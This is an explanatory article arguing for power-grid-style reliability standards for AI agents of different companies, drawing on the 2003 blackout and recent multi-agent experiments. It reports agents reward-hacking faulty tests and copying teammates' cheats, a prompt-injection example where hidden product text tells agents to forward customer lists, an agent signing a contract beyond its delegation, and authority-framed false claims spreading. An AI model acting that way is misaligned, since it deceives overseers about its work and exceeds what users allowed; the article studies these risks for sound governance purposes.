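# Reliability standards for interconnected AI agents, modeled on power grid governance

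## What is being proposed, and why compare AI agents to a power grid?

A reliability standard is a rule on how a participant in a shared system must plan, operate or respond so that its failure does not spread to others. Power companies in North America have worked under legally enforceable reliability standards since 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them and oversees their enforcement. The proposal is to create a similar system for AI agents that belong to different companies and act on one another's outputs. An AI agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software, spending money or instructing other agents, with little human direction.

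Suppose a data fault counts a week's sales twice, so a retailer's ordering agent buys double the usual quantity of batteries. The supplier's pricing agent treats the order as a rise in demand and raises the price. Four other retailers have told their ordering agents to buy early whenever that price rises, so those agents buy, and the price rises again. A haulage company now has more loads than trucks, so its booking agent gives the space to the highest bidders and cancels a delivery to a hospital group that has never dealt with the first retailer. Every agent after the first did roughly what its owner set it up to do.

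Nobody could see all of this happen. The retailer has a record of its own order, the supplier has a record of its price changes, and the haulier has a cancelled booking that looks like ordinary business. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that some failures arise between agents, beyond any one company's controls. They give two reasons that fit the battery story. First, each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and it cannot inspect the design or settings of the other companies' agents. Second, once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another company, the owner cannot undo the deal alone. It has to ask the other company, invoke a contract or go to court, all of which are slow compared with agents that trade through the night.

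This scenario is somewhat ahead of current practice. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, and the agents they allowed to interact with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs such as answering customer queries. But consumers' own agents had begun to use those customer services, so a company can become part of a multi-agent system without deciding to build one.

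### The basic concepts

Most current agents consist of a large language model inside software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent. The weak point in delegation is that the receiving agent tends to accept a request without checking that the sender had permission to make it. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) gives a hypothetical case from banking. An attacker gets fabricated customers past an agent that checks identities. The bank's credit agent relies on that check and approves loans, and its payment agent sends the money abroad before any person notices. The bank could inspect all three agents because they all belong to it, but when agents belong to different companies, no single company can inspect them all.

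The bulk power system is the interconnected grid of generators, high-voltage lines and control centres. It largely leaves out local distribution, where a fallen line can affect only one neighbourhood. Scientific American's *Preventing Blackouts* explains that power companies connect their high-voltage lines to help one another balance supply and demand. The same connections allow a shutdown in one area to spread to the next. FERC describes a reliable grid as one that can isolate a failed part and keep working.

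A cascading failure, or cascade, is a failure that spreads because each part that fails overloads or misleads others, so the total damage far exceeds the first fault. It differs from a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a cause. In 2024, for example, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at a great many businesses without the fault having to spread from one computer to another. The distinction matters because cutting links between companies can stop a cascade but can't stop a hundred agents from failing together when they run on the same flawed model.

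Interoperability standards also differ from reliability standards. An interoperability standard is a shared technical format or protocol that lets systems from different makers work together. For example, neighbouring power companies on the same alternating-current network have to run at the same frequency. A NERC reliability standard, by contrast, covers tree trimming under power lines, because trees touching lines have historically been a major cause of cascading blackouts. Even if two companies were electrically compatible in every respect, one could still cause a blackout in the other's network.

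Existing standards for AI agents mostly help them connect. Mohanty says two of them, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make agents easier to integrate. But agents can exchange valid messages in a shared format and still interpret them differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a field labeled "deadline", which two companies can fill in and read without error while giving it different operational meanings.

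The two sorts of standard overlap somewhat, though. In a hypothetical example from the same study, a chatbot asks a booking agent, in ordinary prose, for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If it had received a structured form with the departure airport left blank, it would have stopped and asked. So a good format prevents some faults when one agent hands a task to another. But it also makes connecting agents easier, so any remaining fault can reach more companies.

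*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) calls for both properties in agents that control machinery, and for the reliability that telephone carriers aim for. Its institutional models are the Internet Engineering Task Force and ICANN, which look after the internet's protocols and its names and addresses. Those bodies are a strong precedent for connecting systems across borders, but a weaker one for obliging each participant to contain its own faults, where the grid looks like the better guide.

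### The argument for the comparison

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents that belong to different companies form a shared system, in which the actions of one change what the others do.
2. When an agent in that system fails, much of the harm falls on people and companies other than its owner.
3. The owner therefore has too little private incentive to prevent the failure, since it pays the whole cost of a safeguard and receives only part of the benefit.
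4. So everyone who connects an agent to the system should have to follow common rules, and somebody should enforce them.

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive problem. Suppose a safeguard would cost the battery retailer $50,000 a year and, on average, avert $20,000 of losses to the retailer and $200,000 of losses to everyone else. The retailer declines because the safeguard costs more than it would save the retailer, even though the affected companies together would come out ahead by paying for it.

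Everything before the word "so" is a factual claim that could turn out to be false. For the grid, the claims are well supported. FERC's history of the rules records that the 2003 blackout highlighted how much operators depend on each other, since a problem hundreds of miles away can cause an outage. The incentive problem was visible too. Before the rules became mandatory, each company decided for itself how to maintain reliability, and an expert quoted in Scientific American's *Is the U.S. Grid Better Prepared to Prevent a Repeat* said that deferring maintenance was a tempting way to cut a budget without breaking any rule. Power companies also had limited visibility, somewhat like the retailer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Electrical Blackouts* lists sparse monitoring, with the data not shared between companies, as a common theme in blackout investigations.

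For AI agents, the claim that they form a shared system and the claim that harm spreads through it need separate evidence. Whether they form a shared system depends on how many links exist between them and how tight those links are. A few agents exchanging purchase orders are not a grid, but the links could multiply quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Whether harm spreads depends on whether errors grow or die out as they pass along a chain of agents. A spending limit, or a manager who has to approve large orders, may be enough to stop them.

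The incentive claim seems to me the most open to dispute, because law and contract could fix the incentive without a standards body. If a court would make the retailer pay for the hospital's missing delivery, the retailer would have to count the $200,000 among its own costs.

That remedy works best between companies that deal with each other directly. The hospital group has no contract with the retailer and would struggle even to learn that the retailer's agent started the trouble. It is also unsettled who should pay. The model developers Mohanty interviewed wanted the companies that use agents to be responsible, because they are closest to where the agents act. Those companies replied that developers design the guardrails. Competition also discourages restraint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a company whose agents hold back from a shared resource soon loses out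 to companies whose agents do not. That argument concerns depletion, not cascades, but a company that slows its agents down to protect others faces much the same pressure.

Unlike the factual steps in the argument, the call for common rules depends on a judgement that the harm averted is worth the cost and delay, and a prediction that enforceable standards would work better than liability law or voluntary agreement. Mohanty accepts that failures among agents can cascade but still recommends voluntary commitments with independent verification, arguing that the technology moves fast and the industry has not agreed on what the rules should be. A reader can accept all the factual steps and still reach Mohanty's conclusion.

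### Where the proposal comes from

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, argued in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Congress should copy the grid arrangement for AI. The arrangement appealed to him because Congress had made reliability rules binding but left the drafting and much of the enforcement to an existing industry association, supervised by a government agency. A private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under such supervision is called a self-regulatory organization.

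The case was largely about political feasibility. A California bill, SB-1047, had originally proposed a new state division with power to set standards for AI developers, but industry opposed it and legislators changed it drastically. Covino thought a federal version had no chance but self-regulation might, since Republicans had sponsored, and industry had supported, a bill for a non-government body to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities. AI developers would prefer no rules but might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil, and their existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, could grow into the standards body. Covino conceded that critics would have valid worries about self-policing, lax standards and industry capture of the regulator, and proposed strong government oversight and a voice for civil society in response. Covino also acknowledged that the grid's system took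 decades to evolve. Even the statutory version started slowly, and *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025), a legal study, covers NERC's years from 2005 to 2014 under the heading "Growing Pains".

Covino was writing about developers, the companies that build AI models, and mentioned agents only once, in passing. The article objected that US policy put obligations on deployers, such as banks and hospitals, and spared developers. Covino compared this to regulating the driver and not the carmaker. Applying the grid model to networks of agents therefore extends the proposal and changes who has to follow the standards. NERC's standards bind the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. The closest counterparts in a network of agents are the companies that run them, which are the deployers Covino thought already carried too much of the regulatory burden. The standards would also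 cover developers if they host agents themselves, or if the rules reach the shared models behind common-mode failures, but that takes a further argument.

No established proposal appears to explicitly extend power grid reliability standards to interconnected AI agents, but several works come close. *Looking Forward* (2025) compares cascades among agents to those that engineers have long studied in power grids, and proposes technical remedies, such as redundancy and checks on an AI model's output before a planning agent relies on it. *Assured autonomy* (2025) draws a governance lesson from NERC's standards, that monitoring and fallback belong in the design from the start, but the AI it discusses there helps run the grid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also uses an electricity example, in which agents each manage a local task well but, without global coordination, together cause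 a blackout. The 2026 proposals for an AI self-regulatory body, which Lawfare has traced, are modeled on finance and concern frontier AI.

A second argument starts from the agents themselves. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a late-2025 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, opens with a fictional disaster in 2028. A bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock newcomers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts. The essay concedes that experts could quibble with the details. Its stronger point is that companies will pay for protection against hostile agents or against their own agents going wrong, so consultancies write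 about those risks, but nobody has a commercial reason to work on failure of the whole system.

The essay relies on a survey by the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which sorts the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two of the measures it discusses bear directly on reliability. AI companies could test what happens when their different models interact and publish the results, much as they already publish a description of each new model. Governments might have to require this, because companies may be reluctant to share data with rivals. Governments could also use the emerging standards for how agents communicate to introduce, for instance, a universal ID for agents, comparable to a computer's IP address. Such an ID would help investigators trace the battery order back to the first retailer, but it would not oblige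 the retailer to cap the order, and the essay does not propose a grid-style body that could.

Other writers have compared AI agents to other industries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares shared rules for agents to air traffic control, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because two national systems work within one framework. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* uses shipping as its comparison. Both work well for safe handovers between parties who know about each other. The grid fits the hospital group's position better, since a power company can lose its supply through the fault of a company it has never dealt with. The grid's history is also unusually useful, because much the same network ran for decades on voluntary rules before mandatory ones arrived.

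## How does a local fault black out a region?

Grids store very little electricity relative to what they carry, so power stations have to produce it at almost the instant customers use it. Operators also have little control over its route, unlike a gas company, which can close a valve and send the gas down another pipe. Alternating current spreads over every path between the generators and the customers, and more of it flows where the impedance (roughly, the resistance) is lower. If a utility buys power from a plant two states away, part of that power will travel over lines owned by companies outside the deal. So when a line goes out of service, its load moves immediately to the remaining paths, whoever owns them.

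The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that the extra load heats the remaining lines, which makes the metal expand and the lines sag. If a line sags too close to a tree or another wire, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. A protective relay at each end of the line measures current and voltage, and it disconnects, or "trips", the line when the readings look like a short circuit. The line's load then shifts to the remaining lines, which get hotter still. The September 2003 blackout in Italy, which affected about 56 million people, began this way when current jumped from a Swiss line to a tree. The line tripped, and the lines parallel to it overloaded.

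A fault can also spread through changes in frequency and voltage. All the generators on one alternating-current network turn in step, and in North America they produce current that alternates 60 times a second (60 Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Voltage varies more locally. Heavily loaded lines lower it unless nearby generators supply enough reactive power, the part of their output that sustains the magnetic fields in motors and transformers. Low voltage makes an overload worse, because delivering the same power then takes more current. High voltage is also dangerous, as the Iberian blackout of April 2025 showed.

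Generators have their own relays, since running at the wrong speed can break turbine blades. These relays disconnect the generator if frequency or voltage strays too far. This protects the machine but worsens any power shortage already on the network.

### Four lines and the N-1 rule

Suppose four identical lines run side by side from a group of power stations to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 80 MW, the city receives 320 MW and every line has a fifth of its capacity free. If one line then fails, the other three have to carry about 107 MW each, so they all trip and the city loses power. If each line carries 70 MW instead, for a total of 280 MW, the same fault leaves the other three carrying about 93 MW each, and they stay in service.

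The secure limit is 75 MW per line, because three lines can carry 300 MW, which is 75 MW each when spread over four. A city that stays within this limit satisfies the N-1 rule, which requires a system to keep working within its limits after losing any single component. The owners therefore leave a quarter of the capacity they paid for unused in normal operation. More parallel lines would reduce the unused share, and with ten of them, each could carry 90 MW.

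An inspector who looked at any one line carrying 80 MW would find nothing wrong with it. The danger becomes clear only when someone calculates what the other lines would have to carry if that line failed. On a real network, this takes computers because the lines differ in length and capacity. A program called a state estimator uses measurements to calculate what every line is carrying. A contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each line and generator, one at a time, to check whether the rest of the network would stay within its limits.

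Operators have to apply the rule again after each loss. If the four lines carried 75 MW each and one has failed, the other three are now full at 100 MW each. None is overloaded, but a second loss would put 150 MW on each of the last two. To be secure again, the three lines can carry only 200 MW in total, so the operators have to take 100 MW off them. They can start generators on the city's side of the lines or cut customers off. NERC's operating policy in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to do this.

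The rule therefore assumes that components fail one at a time, with time to recover between failures. It protects much less against common-mode failures. Some areas prepare for losing two components at once (N-2), for example where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

### How far does a cascade run?

In the four-line example a fault takes out either one line or everything. In a large network most cascades stop somewhere in between, and engineers would like to know how far they tend to run. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*, use a branching process, a type of model that also describes epidemics. Each failure causes some further failures, each of those may cause more, and λ (lambda) is the average number that one failure causes directly. A single initial fault leads on average to λ failures in the next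 round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, counting the initial fault, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

| λ | Expected total failures | Chance that the first fault causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column uses a common assumption in these models, that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of causing none is e^(−λ). As λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected damage grows tenfold, but the share of faults that go no further hardly changes. A company that judged its safety by how often small faults stayed small would therefore see little sign that λ was approaching 1.

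Cascade sizes also vary widely around the averages. When λ is close to 1, most cascades die out early and a few become enormous. Blackout records from several countries show this pattern, with far more very large blackouts than independent failures could produce. The formula no longer applies when λ is 1 or more. Some cascades still die out by chance, and the rest continue until no components are left to fail, so Dobson and colleagues adjust their estimate of λ for cascades that reach that limit.

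Preventing half of all initial faults halves the expected damage, whatever λ is. Reducing λ from 0.9 to 0.8 also halves the damage, as does reducing it from 0.99 to 0.98. The closer a network is to the threshold, the more it gains from a small improvement in containment.

The model leaves out most of the engineering, including operators, timing and the grid's layout. Adding the layout would not be enough to show how outages spread, because the next line to fail may not be next to the last one. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) distinguishes the pattern in which outages spread from the layout of the grid. A constant λ is also unrealistic. In the four-line example, the first failure causes no others at 70 MW and three others at 80 MW, so λ depends on how heavily people are using the network. It can also rise during a cascade as the remaining lines take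 on more load. Dobson and colleagues first tested their predictions against simulated outages on two standard test networks. The model is best used to summarize how readily failures spread and to compare risks, not to choose specific maintenance work, such as which trees to cut.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history started on a hot but otherwise fairly typical afternoon. At 13:31 a generator near Cleveland shut down while it was supporting the local voltage. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the network in northern Ohio, had to import more power, but its network still met the N-1 rule. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed what happened next from computer logs, tree remains and telephone recordings.

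At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Operators rely on alarms to learn that a line has tripped, and nothing alerted them that the alarms had stopped. When the server that ran the software failed at 14:41, a backup server automatically took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The alarms still didn't work after technicians restarted the main server, but the technicians didn't check with the control room. For over an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that there were no problems.

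At 15:05 the high-voltage Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. From that moment the network no longer met the N-1 rule, and nobody at FirstEnergy knew. The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree at 15:32 while loaded to 88% of its rating, and the Star–South Canton line followed at 15:41, at 93% of its emergency rating.

All three lines were within their emergency limits when they failed, but trees had grown into space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear. The N-1 rule protects poorly against a weakness that several lines share. The second line failed only 26 minutes after the first, so even operators who knew about the first loss could have stayed within the 30-minute allowance and still acted too late.

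Other people had noticed that something was wrong. American Electric Power, the utility to the south, called at 14:32 about a line the two companies shared, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and took no action. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about electrical disturbances, saying on the second call, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." One FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem".

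With three big lines gone, power shifted onto the smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron. These overloaded and sagged, and sixteen eventually failed. One carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later the Sammis–Star line tripped, which cut the last high-capacity route into northern Ohio from the southeast. Sammis–Star was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that its relay registered a distant short circuit, although nothing had touched the line.

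Once the Sammis–Star line tripped, the blackout could not be stopped. The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before then, about 2% of the load eventually lost, would have averted it. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this, and its operators didn't understand their situation well enough to do it by hand.

For the next three minutes the network stabilized after each loss. Then two more big lines in Ohio tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and power began to swing across several states. At 16:10:36 lines across Michigan started to trip, and within three seconds Cleveland had lost its last big line to Pennsylvania. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw outside power only through Ontario. Power surged counterclockwise around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and the flow into Michigan jumped from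 about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays along the route disconnected one line after another. By 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern network, without enough generation to meet its demand, and it soon broke into smaller pieces.

The cascade was over by 16:13, seven minutes after the loss of Sammis–Star. It shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. The affected area, in eight US states and Ontario, had an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. NERC later identified seven violations of its standards, which were voluntary at the time.

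A constant λ would fit the generator losses badly. Only 29 units tripped in the nearly five minutes after the loss of Sammis–Star. Another 50 tripped in the following seven seconds, and 431 after the Northeast had broken away.

### Defences, and how they spread the failure

Grid engineers expect equipment to fail, so they put several defences between a fault and a blackout. The most basic is spare capacity in generators and lines. During the 2003 blackout, many generators in the Midwest were already supplying all the reactive power they could. Operators in New York, New England and the mid-Atlantic states had prepared for high demand that afternoon and still had reactive power in reserve, which helped steady the voltage when the surges came.

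Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. In the Northeast, it starts when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz and disconnects more blocks of customers if the frequency keeps falling. It is meant to bring demand back into line with supply before generators start to disconnect, at around 57.5 Hz. On August 14, these schemes shed roughly 25,000 MW. They helped keep most of New England running, but New York City lost power even though its utility, Consolidated Edison, shed over 40% of its load. Generators were disconnecting at the same time, and the power swings were too large and fast for supply and demand to rebalance.

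Load shedding can also cut too much demand. When the grid split, two large Ontario hydroelectric stations ended up connected to western New York's side. Their output and the load shedding there together left more supply than demand. The frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, and protective systems shut down nuclear units that the area might have used.

Relays did more than any other defence to spread the cascade. Each line's relay has a backup setting, called zone 3, that detects faults well beyond the end of the line. If a neighbouring line has a short circuit and its own protection fails, zone 3 disconnects the faulty section from further away after a second or two. This works for an isolated fault, but an overloaded line with low voltage produces much the same readings as a distant short circuit, so zone 3 can disconnect a healthy line when the network most needs it. Sammis–Star tripped this way,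 and in the next five minutes thirteen other important lines tripped on zone 3 settings or on other settings adjusted to work the same way.

All of these relays worked as designed. The task force concluded that they greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. Without them, some overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which could have given operators enough time to recognise the problem and cut off customers. It is hard to be sure, because the time depends on the wind speed and ground clearance along every line. The 1965 blackout, however, did begin with the setting of a protective relay, on a line from an Ontario hydroelectric station. It cut power to over 30 million people, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*.

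Generator protection had a similar flaw. Some units were set to disconnect when voltage fell to a threshold of 90% of normal or higher, although the investigators thought the threshold should be no higher than 80%. Many owners had also chosen settings without regard to their region's load-shedding scheme, so their generators disconnected before the scheme could restore the balance. Plant owners have the same incentive as the battery retailer, because an owner who keeps a generator connected for too long pays for the broken turbine, whereas disconnecting too early mostly harms everyone else.

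Separation into islands can stop a cascade by cutting its path. An island is a part of the network that has disconnected from the rest and has to balance its own supply and demand. New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces formed one that was close to balance, and most of it kept power. Another, mostly in western New York, kept supplying about 5,700 MW of customer demand and became the starting point for restoring power to New York and Ontario. Québec was almost unaffected because its links to its neighbours use direct current, which blocks frequency swings. However, such links can't give instant help when a generator fails.

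These boundaries were unplanned and fell where long lines with sensitive relays happened to trip first. Islands that were short of generation collapsed. The task force studied whether engineers should plan the cuts in advance and advised against it. It found no signal on August 14 that could have triggered a planned separation in time, and the separation could itself have set off swings as damaging as the one it was meant to block. Automatic triggers can also misfire. In New Brunswick, a different scheme was designed to disconnect generators if the province lost its main line to New England. The surge set it off while the line was still intact, needlessly disconnecting 380 MW of generation.

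Relays and generators respond only to conditions at their own location, so the grid also has reliability coordinators, which monitor many companies' networks. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 such networks. On August 14 its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off the automatic runs to fix a fault and forgot to turn them back on. After a colleague restarted them, the program still failed because its data didn't show that a line had tripped in southern Ohio, in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM. The line had no real electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network, but without its status MISO couldn't calculate how close that network was to collapse.

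PJM and American Electric Power spotted an overload on one of the lines into Cleveland. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had already tripped, and they started arranging cuts to scheduled power sales, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and would hardly have helped. A coordinator has to see the danger and order the right response before the cascade begins. In 2003, coordinators had an hour to do this, between the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line and the loss of Sammis–Star.

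## Do failures cascade among AI agents?

When a power line fails, its load shifts automatically onto neighbouring lines, but a fault in one AI agent usually spreads only if the next agent decides to act on it. The haulage company's booking agent could have refused to cancel a hospital delivery without a person's approval, which would have ended the chain of failures. Links between agents make a cascade possible, but whether one happens depends largely on how often the receiving agents accept faulty input. Most of the experiments that measure this acceptance rate are from 2025 and 2026.

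### How a fault gets from one agent to another

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent takes a false output as fact | A supplier's agent reports stock that does not exist, and a retailer's agent promises delivery dates based on it. |
| An agent passes on a malicious instruction | Hidden text in a product description tells any agent that reads it to forward its customer list and repeat the text in its own messages. |
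| Agents copy a bad practice | A buying agent splits a large order to stay under an approval limit, and other agents that can see its records do the same. |
| Retries flood a shared service | A payment service slows down, every waiting agent resends its request, and the extra traffic stops the service altogether. |
| An agent misuses delegated authority | A manager asks for a draft contract, and an agent three handoffs later signs it. |
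| Agents react to each other's strategies | Two pricing agents each aim to stay slightly above the other, so the price climbs without limit. |
| Agents share a flaw | An update makes a widely used model misread dates, and agents at a hundred companies miss deadlines on the same morning. |

A shared flaw causes a common-mode failure. The other routes can all produce cascades.

Retries are the closest match to an overloaded power line. Suppose a payment service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally gets 800. A one-minute fault cuts its capacity to 500, so 300 requests fail. If the agents resend each failed request once, the service gets 1,100 requests in the next minute, 100 of them fail, and traffic is back within capacity a minute later. If they send three new requests for every one that fails, the service gets 1,700 requests in the next minute and 2,900 in the one after that, so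 it stays overloaded even though the fault is over. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists runaway retries among the ways an agent can fail, but none of the experiments below measures them.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments on five OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, and fixed each design and prediction in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

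Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

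Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record, which showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect was smaller in other OpenAI models. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without an accepted cheat to copy and 86% did after seeing one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%.

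In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no earlier cheating to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code in the record still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

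Vaid tested how far a single cheat could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record had no labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from planted honest agents held the total to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

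That last result makes it hard to estimate a general rate of spread from the study, since the same model in the same kind of network produced either a sizeable outbreak or none. The choice of model matters just as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But this may not hold across versions or settings. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Agents in these experiments also had a reason to copy, because honest code could never pass the faulty test. Many business errors give agents no such reason to repeat them.

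### False claims

Agents can accept a false claim even when they gain nothing from it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a false claim in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work, using a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to check the others' work.

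How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor agent assigns work to the others. An error that started with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of the team, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it.

Xie and colleagues also sent false claims as ordinary messages. In nearly all the combinations of framework and task they report, a bare claim corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of attempts. Making the claim seem authoritative, by adding a phrase such as "per company policy" or presenting it as an urgent security fix, raised the success rate above 75% in five frameworks and to between a third and a half in the sixth.

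An agent at another company normally receives messages, not standing instructions, so the test with messages is the better guide to trade between companies. Its results are partly reassuring, because most errors did not spread when nothing was added to make them credible. But a supplier is the natural authority on its own stock and prices, so its honest mistakes already have the credibility that Xie and colleagues had to add to their test errors.

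Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation of up to a million agents in which one doctored image made agents pass harmful instructions to one another. The number of steps to reach the whole network grew only logarithmically with the network's size. For comparison, if the number of infected agents doubles at every step, one infected agent becomes more than a million in 20 steps.

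Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents, and the evidence on ordinary mistakes is mixed. In an experiment in the same survey, the now-dated GPT-3.5 rewrote each of 100 news articles eight times in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article, and its correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found mostly the opposite in 500 runs with newer models. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, although factual accuracy also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

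The difference is probably partly due to what each agent could see. In the chains, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, which it could use to spot mistakes. In the rewriting test, each step built on the previous version, so a lost fact was hard to recover. The battery supplier's situation is more like the rewriting test. Its agent sees the retailer's order but not the sales figures behind it, so it can't discover that a week's sales were counted twice.

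### More links, more spread?

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) directly varied the number of links between agents. They connected six copies of grok-4.3, planted a false claim with one of them, and counted how many neighbours adopted it over 36 tasks.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the claim in the first round |
|---|---|
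| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 |

In every arrangement, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim. The extra links created more opportunities for agents to adopt it, but did not make them more gullible. This raised λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes in the branching-process model, from below 1 to above 1.

The cascades still stayed small. On the 12 tasks the researchers ran to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. With only six agents, a cascade soon runs out of new agents to reach, so the experiment can't show how far one would spread at the same λ in a market of thousands of agents.

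Niu and colleagues also prove that the danger of a new link depends on whether it adds communication. Adding partners increases the spread if an agent sends each one a full-strength message, but if it divides a fixed amount of communication among them, the threshold for a cascade does not depend on the number of links. A retailer that announces a wrong price to ten partners is an example of the first case. One that splits a single wrong order among ten suppliers is closer to the second, since each supplier receives only a tenth of the error.

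Links also let agents compare answers. In one of the researchers' calculations, agents that are each right 65% of the time need a majority vote with 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. So a rule that cut links to stop errors spreading could also leave more errors uncorrected. But the calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently.

### Agents that share a model

It is a poor assumption that agents fail independently when they run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, using fixed scoring rules and no AI judge. When both agents ran mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed.

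Suppose each copy fails on 10% of tasks. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks, but with the overlap Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5%. A company that added the second copy as a safety check and assumed independence would believe it had cut undetected failures tenfold when it had barely reduced them.

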